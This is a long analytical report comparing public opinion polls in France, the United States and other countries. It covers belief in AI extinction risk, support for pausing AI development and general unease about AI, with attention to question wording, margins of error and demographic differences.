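| Accept that one's country falls behind for safer AI | 42.6% | 43% |
| Do not accept falling behind | 40.2% | 37% |
| Warnings from AI labs are sincere | 49.2% | about half |
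| Warnings are marketing | 25.4% | 26% |

Support for a pause is almost identical in France and the United States, at 59 and 61 percent once the undecided are left out. In AXA's survey three years earlier, the French were six points less likely than the Americans to want one. Either that gap has closed or it came from AXA's wording and sample. It was the only figure so far that pointed to French reluctance to restrain AI, and a larger, more recent poll doesn't reproduce it.

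The American version of the pause question described today's AI as "good enough" and offered a choice between pausing development to reduce risks and continuing it for its benefits. People who would like AI to advance more slowly had no obvious option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, so some of the 48 percent in each country may want less than a halt.

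National differences are clearer on falling behind. Levy reports that about 53 percent of Britons and Canadians would accept their country falling behind if this made AI safer, roughly ten points more than in France. The margin for the gap is about three points, so here France really does differ from Britain. It does not differ from the United States, where Sputnik, the only source for the American figure, reports 43 percent. (Sputnik's other numbers from the poll agree with those in The Express Tribune, which is some reassurance.)

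In France, the 2.4-point lead of those who would accept falling behind is a statistical tie, because the margin of error for that lead is 3.9 points. The formula for this margin accounts for both answers coming from the same sample, where choosing one rules out the other. The French are evenly divided about how much competitiveness to give up for safety. This division is the poll's best support for the idea that France puts the AI race ahead of caution, but Americans are about as reluctant to fall behind.

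The question about sincerity measures support for an argument common among French critics, including the trade union magazine quoted earlier, that talk of extinction serves the companies that produce it. A quarter of the French and a quarter of Americans agree that the labs' warnings are a marketing move. Any special success the argument has had in France has been among people who write about AI.

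### Divisions inside France

Support for a pause varied only modestly by party in France. It was 55.8 percent among voters for the New Popular Front, the left-wing alliance, 50.6 percent among supporters of Ensemble, President Macron's centrist coalition, and 48.4 percent among those of the far-right National Rally. All three figures are above the national figure of 48.3 percent, so other respondents, including non-voters, must have been less keen on a pause or less sure what they thought.

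The 7.4-point gap between the left and the National Rally is about half the gap in the United States, where 58 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44 percent of Donald Trump's voters. Germany shows a similar pattern on its differently worded question, with support falling from 72 percent among Green supporters to 61 percent among those of the far-right AfD. The left is more willing to stop in all three countries, but the right isn't solidly opposed in any of them. Voters for Macron's coalition, whose government earned France much of its reputation, were slightly more favourable to a pause than the country as a whole. The sample included perhaps a few hundred of them, so the two-point difference could easily be chance.

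Sex matters far more. Half of French men (50.3 percent) refused to let France fall behind for the sake of safer AI, compared with 31 percent of women. If the sample was split about evenly between men and women, the margin of error for that difference is roughly four points. The 19-point gap between French men and women is larger than the ten-point gap between France and Britain on the same question, so the French average hides a large difference within the country. German men were also more likely than German women to oppose a halt, by 24 percent to 16.

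The results by age are less clear. In France, support for a pause was highest among those aged 18 to 24, at 55.3 percent. This group makes up about a tenth of French adults, which would mean about 200 respondents and a margin of error of seven points. Its lead over other age groups is therefore uncertain. Those aged 25 to 34 were unusually suspicious of the labs, and 34.2 percent regarded the warnings as marketing. In Germany, support for a halt tended to rise with age. This may be due to the conditional wording of the German question, or young people in the two countries may have different views.

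### How far the poll can be trusted

The six-country comparison so far relies on samples from one company, Public First. The firm has no affiliation with Public First Action, an American political group, according to GZERO Media (2026), which was reporting on the firm's earlier survey of 15 countries. The Quinnipiac University Poll can't serve as a second source for the comparison because it surveyed only Americans and measured concern.

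The samples were also entirely online, so they leave out people who avoid the internet, who are probably older than average and less exposed to AI. This would distort the comparison only if such people are more common in one country or hold different views there. A bias of two or three points is quite possible, which could break the tie on the total but not turn it into a large gap.

#### A week of alarming news

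The fieldwork came at an unusual time. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives and saying that those building AI believed it could kill everyone. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading American companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Public First began polling the day after the New York Times covered Amodei's appeal.

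The warnings probably raised the figures in all six countries, so 62.3 percent is a poor guide to what the French think in a month without such news. The comparison depends on whether the news moved some countries more than others. The French total is 0.7 points below the American one, within the 2.9-point margin. If the week's events raised the French total by only about 2.5 points more than the American one, the poll would be hiding a real French deficit, and nobody can rule out an effect that small.

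There is no particular reason, however, to expect that the news moved the French more than the Americans. The companies, the researcher and the executives were American or based in America, so the story probably had more effect there. In that case the poll understates French belief relative to American belief. Trump was also dismissing the danger, which put pressure on American opinion in the other direction. A few days later, YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A French deficit of ten points might justify the reputation, but the news could have hidden one that large only if it moved the French about nine points more than the Americans. The largest shock in YouGov's British series, the invasion of Ukraine, moved answers by 18 points in total.

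#### The scale and its translation

Levy gives the French answers as *modéré*, *important* and *quasi certain*. If these were the words on the questionnaire, the top of the scale translates well, since *quasi certain* means "almost certain". *Important* is a less exact match for "significant", because it means large, while "significant" can mean only large enough to matter. English speakers might therefore choose that answer more readily, but the French chose it more often.

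None of this affects the total, which depends only on where respondents draw the line between a small risk and a moderate one. *Modéré* and "moderate" are similar words, but both are vague, and nobody knows whether a typical French respondent starts calling a risk moderate at 5 percent or at 30. If the French are readier than Americans to use the word for small risks, equal totals would hide lower French estimates. Asking for a percentage would avoid this problem but would confuse people who are not used to giving one. The same uncertainty applies to the German and Spanish versions, and could explain part of their lower totals.

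The scale also makes the headline figure look more impressive than it is. Three of the five graded answers count as "at least moderate", so random answers would produce a total of 60 percent, close to the French 62.3 percent. The answers were clearly not random, because random answers would have put 20 percent at "no risk" instead of 6 or 7. But "moderate" is the middle of the scale, and it attracts people who have never thought about the matter. It would be safer to say that a little over a third of the French think the risk is significant or worse, and that another quarter do not reject it. Americans answered on the same scale and gave much the same answers, so this weakness affects the totals more than the comparison.

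### Is this only a technology panic?

Levy reports a different objection from Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American organization that promotes new technology. Chilson thinks the results follow the familiar pattern of a technology panic, with fear outweighing experience for now, but he expects experience to grow.

In every country polled except Spain, at least a third of adults rarely or never used AI. In France, 22 percent never used it and another 14.2 percent used it less than a few times a month. Spain, where use was more common, was one of the two countries where belief in extinction risk was clearly lower.

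But Germany was the other, and a third or more of Germans hardly use AI. The pattern within France also goes against Chilson. Only 4.8 percent of French people aged 18 to 24 had never used AI, yet this age group was the most in favour of a pause. In the United States, frequent users were more concerned about extinction than people who had never used AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes the same pattern between countries. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, and called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

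These counterexamples have limits. Rich countries differ from poor ones in much besides their use of AI, and young people may want a pause because they are worried about finding work. A few years of using chatbots also can't show what people will think after twenty. Following one question over time is a better test. American use of AI grew enormously between 2023 and 2026, yet concern about extinction on YouGov's fixed question was almost the same at the end as at the start, which suggests that if familiarity reduces the fear, it does so slowly.

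Chilson's objection also concerns why people in all six countries give alarmed answers, rather than how the countries differ. He may be partly right, since few respondents can have studied the arguments. But if the French and the Americans were equally panicked, the French would still be no more dismissive than the Americans.

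## Checking the result against French national polls

The French figure of 62.3 percent, which Loupia reported, came from a foreign pollster with a foreign client. French polling companies have asked the public about AI since at least 2018 and have found plenty of unease. But their clients mostly wanted to know about jobs, elections or competitiveness, and hardly any of the questions concern human survival. French polls therefore can't confirm the 62.3 percent, though they can show whether the public is as relaxed about AI as the country's reputation suggests, and which groups are.

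### From 2018 to 2023

In October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Ifop polled about 1,500 people for Impact AI, a group of companies that promotes responsible use of AI. Ifop's *Notoriété et image de l’Intelligence Artificielle auprès des Français et des salariés* (2018) found that 73 percent had a good image of AI and 63 percent trusted it. When Ifop asked people who had heard of AI to say in their own words what they knew about it, 1 percent called it dangerous or frightening.

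Ifop then asked the 37 percent who distrusted AI to pick their main reason from a short list. Job losses came first with 32 percent, followed by privacy and data protection with 28 percent. Eighteen percent chose the risk that AI would misinterpret things, and another 18 percent, or about 7 percent of all French adults, chose the fear that it would surpass human intelligence.

The 7 percent is a poor estimate of how many people feared being outsmarted by a machine. Each person could give only one reason, and Ifop didn't ask the 63 percent who trusted AI, some of whom may have had the same fear. This fear is also very different from a fear of being killed by a machine.

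By the spring of 2023 the mood was different. Cluster17, a polling company founded by academics, surveyed 2,242 adults for the weekly magazine Le Point on 15 and 16 April, when ChatGPT was less than five months old. Cluster17's *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) reports whether they considered AI and text generators progress for humanity, a danger for humanity, both or neither. Only 8 percent chose progress alone, while 28 percent chose danger alone and 51 percent chose both, so 79 percent saw at least some danger.

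This question comes closer to the subject of extinction than any other French question discussed here, and its result is higher than Public First's. But the two questions don't measure the same thing. *Un progrès pour l'humanité* is a stock French phrase for something that benefits mankind, so its opposite may only mean something bad for mankind, such as mass unemployment or a generation that can't write. A respondent could tick "both" without having thought about survival.

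Ifop polled the French about AI again on 2 and 3 May 2023, for Talan, a technology consultancy. According to Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2023), 68 percent of 1,008 adults had fears about the emergence of generative AI, which produces text and images. Of the whole sample, 39 percent said they had "a little" fear and 29 percent said "a lot". The online questionnaire also contained ten statements about the technology, on subjects including copyright, data security, false information and schools, but none about extinction or losing control of AI.

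### From late 2024 to 2026

Those polls are out of date, because most French people had never used a chatbot when they were taken. *Vivre avec l'intelligence artificielle* (Truchot, 2024) reports on a later Ipsos study for the Entretiens de Royaumont, a French conference. Half the population said they were afraid of AI, and two thirds expected it to bring opportunities and solutions. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one person in six must have given both answers.

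Cluster17 polled about 1,500 adults for Le Point again on 4–7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. According to *Le regard des Français sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), 49 percent called AI progress, 25 percent called it a threat and 26 percent said neither. The 25 percent is close to the 28 percent of April 2023, but this doesn't show that opinion was stable, because Cluster17 had dropped the words "for humanity" and the answer "both", which half the sample had chosen in 2023. The figures suggest that most people who would have answered "both" chose "progress" or "neither" instead.

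One question was nearly the same in both polls, and the answers showed less concern in the second. The share who would let AI develop freely rose from 6 to 14 percent, while the share who would prevent its development fell from 8 to 5 percent. Both changes are larger than the margin of error, though a large majority wanted regulation each time.

Three months later, Toluna Harris polled 1,025 adults for Google and Euralia, a public affairs consultancy. Gérard, Reich and Riedler (2025) report in *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l’Intelligence Artificielle* that 47 percent thought AI had positive effects on French society and 37 percent thought it had negative ones. The negative share is notable because Google has an obvious interest in a favorable result.

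In the Elabe poll of June 2026, 54 percent chose "threat" and 45 percent chose "opportunity". Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026) reports that the Hauts-de-France region, in northern France, commissioned the poll and that the fieldwork took place on 1 and 2 June. The resignation and the executives' appeals came three months later, in September, so they can't explain the result.

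Excluding respondents who chose a middle answer or had no opinion, the negative share was 34 percent for Cluster17 in February 2025, 44 percent for Toluna Harris that May and 55 percent for Elabe in June 2026. Some of this 21-point rise over sixteen months may be real, but the polls used different panels and asked different questions: "progress or threat", "positive or negative effects" and "threat or opportunity". "Progress" is probably the easiest favourable answer to give, since people can consider a technology an advance and still expect to be worse off because of it. Repeating any one of these questions would show how much opinion had moved.

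### What people mean by a threat

In June 2023, Toluna Harris asked 1,000 French people aged 18 to 65 about the dangers of AI. Lévy, Reich and Ollivier (2023), in *L'intelligence artificielle dans le monde du travail*, found that 51 percent saw AI as a danger for the world of work, but only 38 percent saw it as a danger for their own careers. Fifty-seven percent saw a danger for employees in general, and 27 percent for employers. Fifty-three percent saw a danger for France's place in the world economy, because the country might come to depend on the powers that dominate the AI market, such as the United States and China.

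The same respondents were worried about fake news (85 percent), violations of privacy (84 percent) and violations of copyright (84 percent). Worry about fake news is so common that it alone could explain every one of Elabe's "threat" answers, even if none of those people had heard of extinction risk.

Later polls are consistent with this. In February 2025, Cluster17 also asked about particular fields, and 60 percent saw AI as a threat to information, 49 percent to culture and 7 percent to medicine, where 76 percent saw an opportunity. The 25 percent who called AI a threat overall had presumably weighed these fields against each other. Ifop's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), a July 2026 poll of 1,000 adults for the think tank Le Laboratoire de la République, is only about elections. Forty percent saw AI as a risk for democracy and another 38 percent as both a risk and an opportunity, while 86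 percent feared that faked videos or recordings could influence the presidential election.

Fear for one's own job doesn't explain all the alarm. In Cluster17's *Rapport des Français à robotisation et à l'IA* (2023), a June 2023 poll, only 24 percent of manual workers thought AI could do any part of their work, and 37 percent of those felt threatened by it, or about 9 percent of all manual workers. A similar calculation for robots gives 19 percent, so at most 28 percent felt threatened by one or the other. Yet two months earlier, 37 percent of manual workers had called AI a danger for humanity and nothing else. Some of them must have been thinking of other people's jobs, or of something other than jobs.

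On the 2018 list of fears, AI surpassing human intelligence ranked well behind jobs and data, but that poll is eight years old, and the question went to people who distrusted AI and allowed them one choice each. The later lists leave catastrophe out, so they can't show how it ranks. In 2018 Ifop also asked people with a bad image of AI to explain it in their own words. Replacement of humans and lost jobs came first with 17 percent, and 7 percent expressed a general fear. No category in the published results mentions the end of humanity. Open-ended questions produce few mentions of AI catastrophe in Britain and America too, so France isn't distinctive in this respect.

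A low "threat" figure is equally weak evidence of disbelief. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also sees a moderate risk that it will one day destroy us could reasonably call it progress. The 25 percent of February 2025 and the 62.3 percent of September 2026 could therefore both be accurate even if opinion had not changed between the two dates.

### Who is most worried

Cluster17 sorts the French into 16 groups by their political and social views, and its 2025 poll shows how much those groups differ on AI.

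| Group | Who they are | AI is a threat | AI is progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Révoltés | Mostly young and working-class, for social justice, hostile to elites | 52% | 29% |
| Réfractaires | Mostly working-class, hostile to elites, immigration and the EU | 48% | 30% |
| Sociaux-Patriotes | Hostile to immigration and the EU, in favour of public services | 48% | 25% |
| Multiculturalistes | Young, highly educated, very progressive, many in education and culture | 26% | 36% |
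| Sociaux-Démocrates | Moderate left, pro-European | 15% | 58% |
| Centristes | Well-off graduates, pro-European, economically liberal | 6% | 72% |

The groups are small. The Révoltés make up about 4 percent of the population, which would mean roughly 60 respondents and a margin of error of about 13 points. The 46-point gap between them and the Centristes is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the order of the top three groups.

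These figures cut across left and right. The Révoltés want social justice and the Réfractaires want closed borders, but both distrust the people in charge. The pattern is similar by party. Thirty-five percent of voters for the radical left party La France insoumise called AI a threat, as did 30 percent of those for the far-right National Rally. The figure was 20 percent for the conservative Républicains, 15 percent for the Socialists and their allies, and 10 percent for Renaissance, President Macron's party. Perhaps people who think the country is badly run also expect it to handle a new technology badly.

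Women were more likely than men to call AI a threat (29 percent compared with 22 percent). Seventeen percent of people aged 18 to 24 saw a threat, compared with between 24 and 28 percent in every older age group.

In Elabe's poll, 87 percent of people aged 18 to 34 used AI, compared with 54 percent of those over 50, Xinhua reports. Use was also higher among managers and professionals (86 percent) than among manual workers (56 percent), and higher in large cities (71 percent) than in the countryside (57 percent). The groups that use AI most are roughly those that think best of it. In the 2025 Toluna Harris poll, Gérard and colleagues found that only 16 percent of regular users thought AI had a negative effect on society, against 60 percent of non-users. Use may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it, and a single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

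Young people only partly fit this pattern. They use AI the most and were the least likely to call it a threat, yet Public First found them the most in favour of a pause. CIANum, a council that advises the French government on AI and digital matters, ran an open consultation from December 2025 to January 2026 and also found young people more worried than their elders. Clerical and manual workers were worried too, managers less so, and the worry was mainly about changes to work. The 6,122 participants were self-selected, but someone starting a career has good reason to use AI every day and to worry about what it will do to their job.

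### Are educated people less alarmed?

The officials, scientists and journalists who gave France its reputation nearly all have degrees. If educated French people were much calmer than the rest, a visitor who mostly met them could misjudge the country. Four polls break down their answers by education. Cluster17 defines the most educated group as people with at least five years of higher education, Toluna Harris as those with more than two years, and Ifop as those with any qualification above the baccalauréat, the examination at the end of secondary school.

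| Poll | Answer | Below the baccalauréat | Most educated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster17, April 2023 | AI is a danger for humanity | 41% | 11% |
| Cluster17, April 2023 | A danger, or both a danger and progress | 76% | 74% |
| Ifop, May 2023 | Has fears about generative AI | 61% | 76% |
| Cluster17, February 2025 | AI is a threat | 37% | 15% |
| Gérard and colleagues, May 2025 | AI has negative effects on French society | 46% | 34% |

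The most educated respondents were clearly less negative when they had to give an overall verdict, but they were about as likely as everyone else to see some danger. In April 2023, 63 percent of them answered that AI was both progress and a danger, and counting "both" answers together with "danger" almost removes the 30-point gap between education levels. Similarly, 13 percent of managers and professionals and 37 percent of manual workers chose "danger" alone, but 77 percent of each group chose either "danger" or "both".

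The match looks slightly closer than it is, because people with little education were more likely to say they didn't know. Among those with an opinion, 85 percent of people educated below baccalauréat level and 76 percent of the most educated saw at least some danger. The remaining difference of about nine points is real, but much smaller than the headline difference.

Ifop found the opposite, with educated people 15 points more likely to have fears. Part of the reason is that 85 percent of them had heard of generative AI, compared with 59 percent of people below the baccalauréat, and people who had heard of it were more afraid (73 percent against 57). But that difference in awareness would produce a gap of only about four points. The wording of the question probably explains much of the rest. It asked whether people had any fears, and someone who sees both good and bad in AI can say yes.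 Most of the additional fear among educated people was mild. 32 percent of them were afraid "a lot", against 27 percent of the less educated, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Education doesn't fully explain the differences either. The Multiculturalistes are among the most educated of Cluster17's groups, but in 2025 they were no calmer than the country as a whole. The Centristes, also graduates, were the calmest group. A foreign diplomat whose French contacts were ministers' advisers and company directors would mostly have met people like the Centristes, and would have heard different views from schoolteachers and theatre directors.

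This makes it easier to see how a calm elite could have given the whole country its reputation. It doesn't show that the elite dismisses extinction, since none of these questions was about extinction. In 2023, 74 percent of people who had voted for Macron saw at least some danger for humanity, not very far below the 82 percent among Marine Le Pen's voters. In the Public First poll, supporters of Macron's coalition were no less willing than the rest of the country to pause AI development.

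### The question French clients don't ask

None of the three Ifop polls discussed here, from 2018, 2023 and 2026, includes a question about extinction or humans losing control of AI. Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans about AI ending the human race. Ifop may have asked a similar question for another client, but no comparable French series has become part of the debate.

The clients' interests explain much of this omission. A consultancy that advises companies on technology wants to know whether employees use AI, a think tank concerned with the republic asks about elections, and Google asks about the economy. The omission is therefore not evidence of what the public believes, but it may have helped the reputation to last. Until Public First's poll, a commentator looking for the French view of extinction would have found plenty of quotations from Yann LeCun and very few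 numbers.

Ordinary political polls have the same gap. Ipsos bva's *Baromètre politique* (2026), a regular survey for the newspaper La Tribune Dimanche and CESI, an engineering school, lets people choose up to three worries from a list of twelve. In June 2026 the list included purchasing power, crime, immigration, terrorism and epidemics, but not AI. In May, 4 percent of respondents chose epidemics, but the poll can't show how many would have chosen AI.

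## Comparing general unease about AI across countries

Most international polls on AI measure general unease, meaning nervousness or negativity about the technology as a whole. People usually cite this measure when they call one nation more relaxed about AI than another, and by it the French are calmer than Americans. In 2025, 35 percent of the French were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 percent of Americans. Yet in the Public First results, the two publics were about equally likely to see at least a moderate risk of extinction, which is puzzling given the difference in general unease.

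### Pew's telephone survey

The 35 and 50 percent come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how people in 25 countries felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Respondents could say they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, an average of about 1,180 per country. It interviewed people in France, Germany and Britain by telephone, which avoids the main weakness of the Public First poll, that it relied on people who are online.

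In France, 35 percent of people were mainly concerned about AI, one point above the median for the 25 countries, and 15 percent were mainly excited, one point below the median. The share mainly concerned was 39 percent in Britain and 29 percent in Germany.

The margin of error for a difference between two of the European samples is just under four points, or nearly five after allowing for weighting. The French are therefore less concerned than Americans and more concerned than Germans, but their four-point gap with the British could be due to chance.

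The American figure should be read with some caution because Pew collected it differently. The 5,023 Americans belonged to a standing panel recruited from random addresses, and they answered online or by telephone in June 2025. People may give more moderate answers to an interviewer than online, which would exaggerate the gap between France and America. But Pew also telephoned Canadians, and 45 percent of them were mainly concerned, ten points more than in France, so the difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole American gap.

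Fifty-two percent of the French had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 47 percent of Americans and 41 percent of Britons, so a lack of awareness doesn't explain why the French are calm.

The age gap within France is about as large as the gap between France and the United States. Twenty-five percent of French adults under 35 were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 42 percent of those aged 50 and over. In the United States the figures were 47 and 54 percent, so young Americans were more likely to be mainly concerned than older French people.

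### The Ipsos AI Monitor

Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022. Respondents say whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous, that these products and services excite them, and that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One person can agree with all three statements. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often feel both.

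Nervousness about AI is well above the 32-country average in Britain. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 62 percent of Britons were nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent, and 29 percent were excited, compared with 51 percent. Ipsos places Britain among the "more anxious anglophone countries", together with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

Opinion of AI improved more in France and Germany than in Britain between 2022 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data from a Stanford University institute, uses the Ipsos series to measure the change. The share of people who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain.

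That trend may not have lasted. British excitement fell by eight points between 2025 and 2026, and the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 38 percent in 2026. French opinion could have changed as quickly, so the French rise up to 2025 is a poor guide to opinion there in the autumn of 2026.

*Médecins, politiques, IA* (2026), another Ipsos survey, describes a strong French peculiarity in whom people trust, based on answers from 31 countries. Only 15 percent of the French had a favourable view of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. But even fewer trusted politicians (8 percent) or influencers (6 percent), so the low figure for AI is probably due largely to a general French habit of distrust. Distrust also differs from unease, since someone may distrust an AI agent because it books the wrong train, yet think it too limited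 to threaten anyone.

### English-speaking and continental countries

YouGov found the clearest split between English-speaking countries and continental Europe. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that in August 2025, the share of people who expected the drawbacks of AI to outweigh the benefits ranged from 31 to 36 percent in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. The range was 14 to 27 percent in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

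The two ranges don't overlap, so France must be below both Britain and the United States. The gap is at least four points, which is about the margin of error for two samples of 1,000, and could be much larger. YouGov found the same split when it asked about AI's effect on people's future careers. In the English-speaking countries, 33 to 36 percent were worried, compared with 21 to 28 percent on the continent.

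YouGov also asked how AI had affected 17 areas of life so far, and respondents in the English-speaking countries tended to be more negative across them. The nine countries differed most on jobs. Britain's net score on job security (positive minus negative answers) was −56, compared with +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain.

The split is less clear in Pew's results. Half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI, the same share as in the United States, as were 47 percent of Greeks. Spain was the most favourable of the nine countries YouGov polled, but Pew found 39 percent of Spaniards mainly concerned, the same share as in Britain.

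How each company reached people may explain some of this. In many countries, Pew found more concern among people who go online less often, and in Italy and Spain older people were over 20 points more likely than the young to be mainly concerned. An online panel probably underrepresents older people who seldom use the internet. Wording may matter too, since a Spaniard can be concerned about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. The contrast between English-speaking and continental countries holds for the four countries compared here, but not throughout Europe.

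*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries in Gallup's survey for Microsoft. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell 2026) describes high levels of worry in Western countries, which suggests that the West differs more from the rest of the world than Western countries differ from one another. Pew had found the opposite balance, with the mainly concerned outnumbering the mainly excited in 23 of its 25 countries. The two surveys covered different countries and years, but the reversal is a good reason to compare countries only within the same poll.

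### The four countries side by side

The table gives the answers for the United States, Britain, France and Germany as percentages. The YouGov rows show the range for the group of countries each country belongs to.

| Answer | US | Britain | France | Germany | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50 | 39 | 35 | 29 | Poushter and colleagues |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38 | 46 | 49 | 53 | Poushter and colleagues |
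| More excited than concerned | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | Poushter and colleagues |
| Drawbacks will outweigh benefits | 31–36 | 31–36 | 14–27 | 14–27 | YouGov |
| Worried about AI and their future career | 33–36 | 33–36 | 21–28 | 21–28 | YouGov |
| Trust own country to regulate AI | 44 | 57 | 47 | 70 | Poushter and colleagues |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI | 43 | 56 | 47 | 71 | Poushter and colleagues |
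| Trust the US to regulate AI | 44 | 37 | 21 | 33 | Poushter and colleagues |

France does not stand out on general unease about AI, because Germany is even calmer. France is similar to the other continental countries in YouGov's survey and falls between Germany and Britain in Pew's. The United States comes closer to standing out, because Pew found it more concerned than each of the others by at least 11 points. But YouGov found Britons and Americans almost equally negative.

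An American visitor could still reasonably conclude that the French worry less about AI than Americans do. The visitor could conclude the same about Germans, even though Germany doesn't share France's reputation for dismissing the risk of AI catastrophe.

The FGS Global's *Radar Pulse*|

 poll shows how soft some of these attitudes are. FGS, a consultancy that advises companies on communication, polled 7,052 people in France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Japan. After hearing about practical benefits of AI, 37 percent moved to a more positive view. The figure was 46 percent in the United States and 44 percent in Germany, which are at opposite ends of Pew's ranking of the four countries. If each country counted equally, the other five, including France, averaged about 34 percent.

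The French journal Le Grand Continent presented the same poll in October 2026 as a revolt against AI. *L'IA a gagné les marchés, mais elle est en train de perdre*, by Camille Putois, a partner at FGS, says in its headline that AI is losing world opinion, while FGS tells companies on its own page that the public is persuadable. Both can be true, but respondents heard only the case for AI, and a list of dangers might have moved just as many the other way. FGS also found that 63 percent wanted AI safety to take precedence over the global AI race, a view as firm in the United States as in Europe, so differences in unease evidently don't carry over to every question about AI.

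### Trust in regulators

The French are closer to the Germans in their feelings about AI, but closer to the Americans in their confidence that their government can regulate it effectively. Forty-seven percent of the French trusted their own country to do so and 45 percent did not, almost the same split as in the United States. In Germany, 70 percent trusted their country.

In France, people who were mainly concerned about AI were less likely to trust their country to regulate it (35 percent) than those who were mainly excited (63 percent). The French were about evenly divided on whether they trusted the European Union to regulate AI, with 47 percent saying they did and 46 percent saying they didn't. Trust in the EU was lower among people who liked the National Rally (38 percent) than among those who didn't (52 percent).

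France does stand apart in its distrust of the United States. Only 21 percent of the French trusted America to regulate AI effectively, the lowest share in any of the 25 countries. The share was 12 points higher in Germany, 16 points higher in Britain and 23 points higher in the United States itself, all gaps far beyond the margin of error. A second pollster would have to find the same thing for France to pass the full test. Poushter and colleagues also found that trust in a country to regulate AI closely follows people's general opinion of that country, so this result may reflect French views of America more than French views of AI.

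### Less unease, similar belief in extinction

Pew found that the share of people mainly concerned about AI was 15 points lower in France than in the United States, while Public First found a difference of less than one point on extinction. Timing might explain part of this discrepancy. Public First polled about eighteen months after Pew's French interviews, and French polls taken between those dates became more negative, although their questions differed. For timing to explain the whole discrepancy, French concern would have had to rise about 15 points more than American concern. A relative rise that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one is quite plausible.

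#### The middle answer

The form of Pew's question explains more of the gap. Forty-nine percent of the French said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, against 38 percent of Americans. These people are still concerned and could easily see a moderate risk of extinction. Adding them to the mainly concerned gives 84 percent in France and 88 percent in the United States, which shrinks the gap from 15 points to four.

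Public First found a similar pattern. Fewer French than American respondents chose the most extreme answer, but the two countries' totals were level. In both polls the French look less emphatic than Americans, but nearly as many of them see something to worry about.

A small calculation shows how much difference in extinction belief the Pew figures should lead us to expect. Suppose that in both countries 80 percent of the mainly concerned see at least a moderate risk of extinction, along with 50 percent of the equally concerned and excited and 30 percent of the mainly excited. The national totals would then be

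United States: 0.50 × 80 + 0.38 × 50 + 0.10 × 30 = 62 percent

France: 0.35 × 80 + 0.49 × 50 + 0.15 × 30 = 57 percent

These three rates are invented. They represent a fairly strong link between unease and belief in extinction, yet they turn the 15-point gap into a gap of five points. With rates of 70, 55 and 40 percent, which represent a weaker link, the gap is about 2.5 points. Public First measured a gap of 0.7 points, with a margin of error of 2.9. That result is consistent with the weaker link but about four points smaller than the stronger link would produce.

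The share of people mainly excited about AI also fits Public First's ranking. Among Public First's six countries, that share was highest in Spain (19 percent) and Germany (17 percent). Loupia reported that these were the only two where people were clearly less likely than the French to see a real extinction risk. If the order were random, the same two countries would have the highest shares one time in fifteen. This is only suggestive, because the pattern was easy to find after the fact and the share of mainly concerned people, which was higher in Spain than in France, doesn't show it.

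#### People without a view

Neutral and "don't know" answers could make the French seem calmer than they are. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 44 percent of French respondents gave one of these answers about the merits of AI in a nine-country survey by Mandate. Someone with no general opinion of AI may still answer "moderate" when a pollster asks about extinction, particularly after a week of alarming news.

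But this can't be the whole explanation. Almost everyone in Pew's survey chose one of the three answers, and the French were still less concerned than the Americans. In YouGov's survey, the share who felt neither positive nor negative about AI ranged only from 33 to 40 percent across the nine countries. And 41 percent of Germans gave Mandate a neutral or "don't know" answer, nearly as many as in France, yet Germans were clearly less likely than the French to see an extinction risk.

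#### Two separate attitudes

The remaining possibility is that general unease and belief in extinction are different attitudes that can rise and fall independently. American age groups provide some of the best evidence for this. In Pew's survey, older Americans were somewhat more likely than young ones to be mainly concerned about AI, but in April 2023 YouGov found that Americans under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. The age patterns are opposite, although the polls were taken two years apart.

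Use of AI shows a similar pattern. Regular users in France were much less likely than non-users to think AI had negative effects on society, while in the United States frequent users were more concerned about extinction than people who never used AI. Frequent users may like the chatbots they have and also vividly imagine what a much stronger one could do.

Nervousness about AI can also be high where more ordinary fears are low. Ipsos found Britons 12 points more likely than the 32-country average to be nervous about AI, but 13 points less likely to expect it to replace them at work within five years.

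French distrust of America might explain such a separation in France. The leading AI companies are American, so a French person might enjoy using AI and still doubt that anyone in Washington will keep the most powerful systems under control. Results from other countries don't support this explanation very well. Trust in the United States to regulate AI was 33 percent in both Canada and Germany, but only the Germans were clearly less likely than the French to see an extinction risk.

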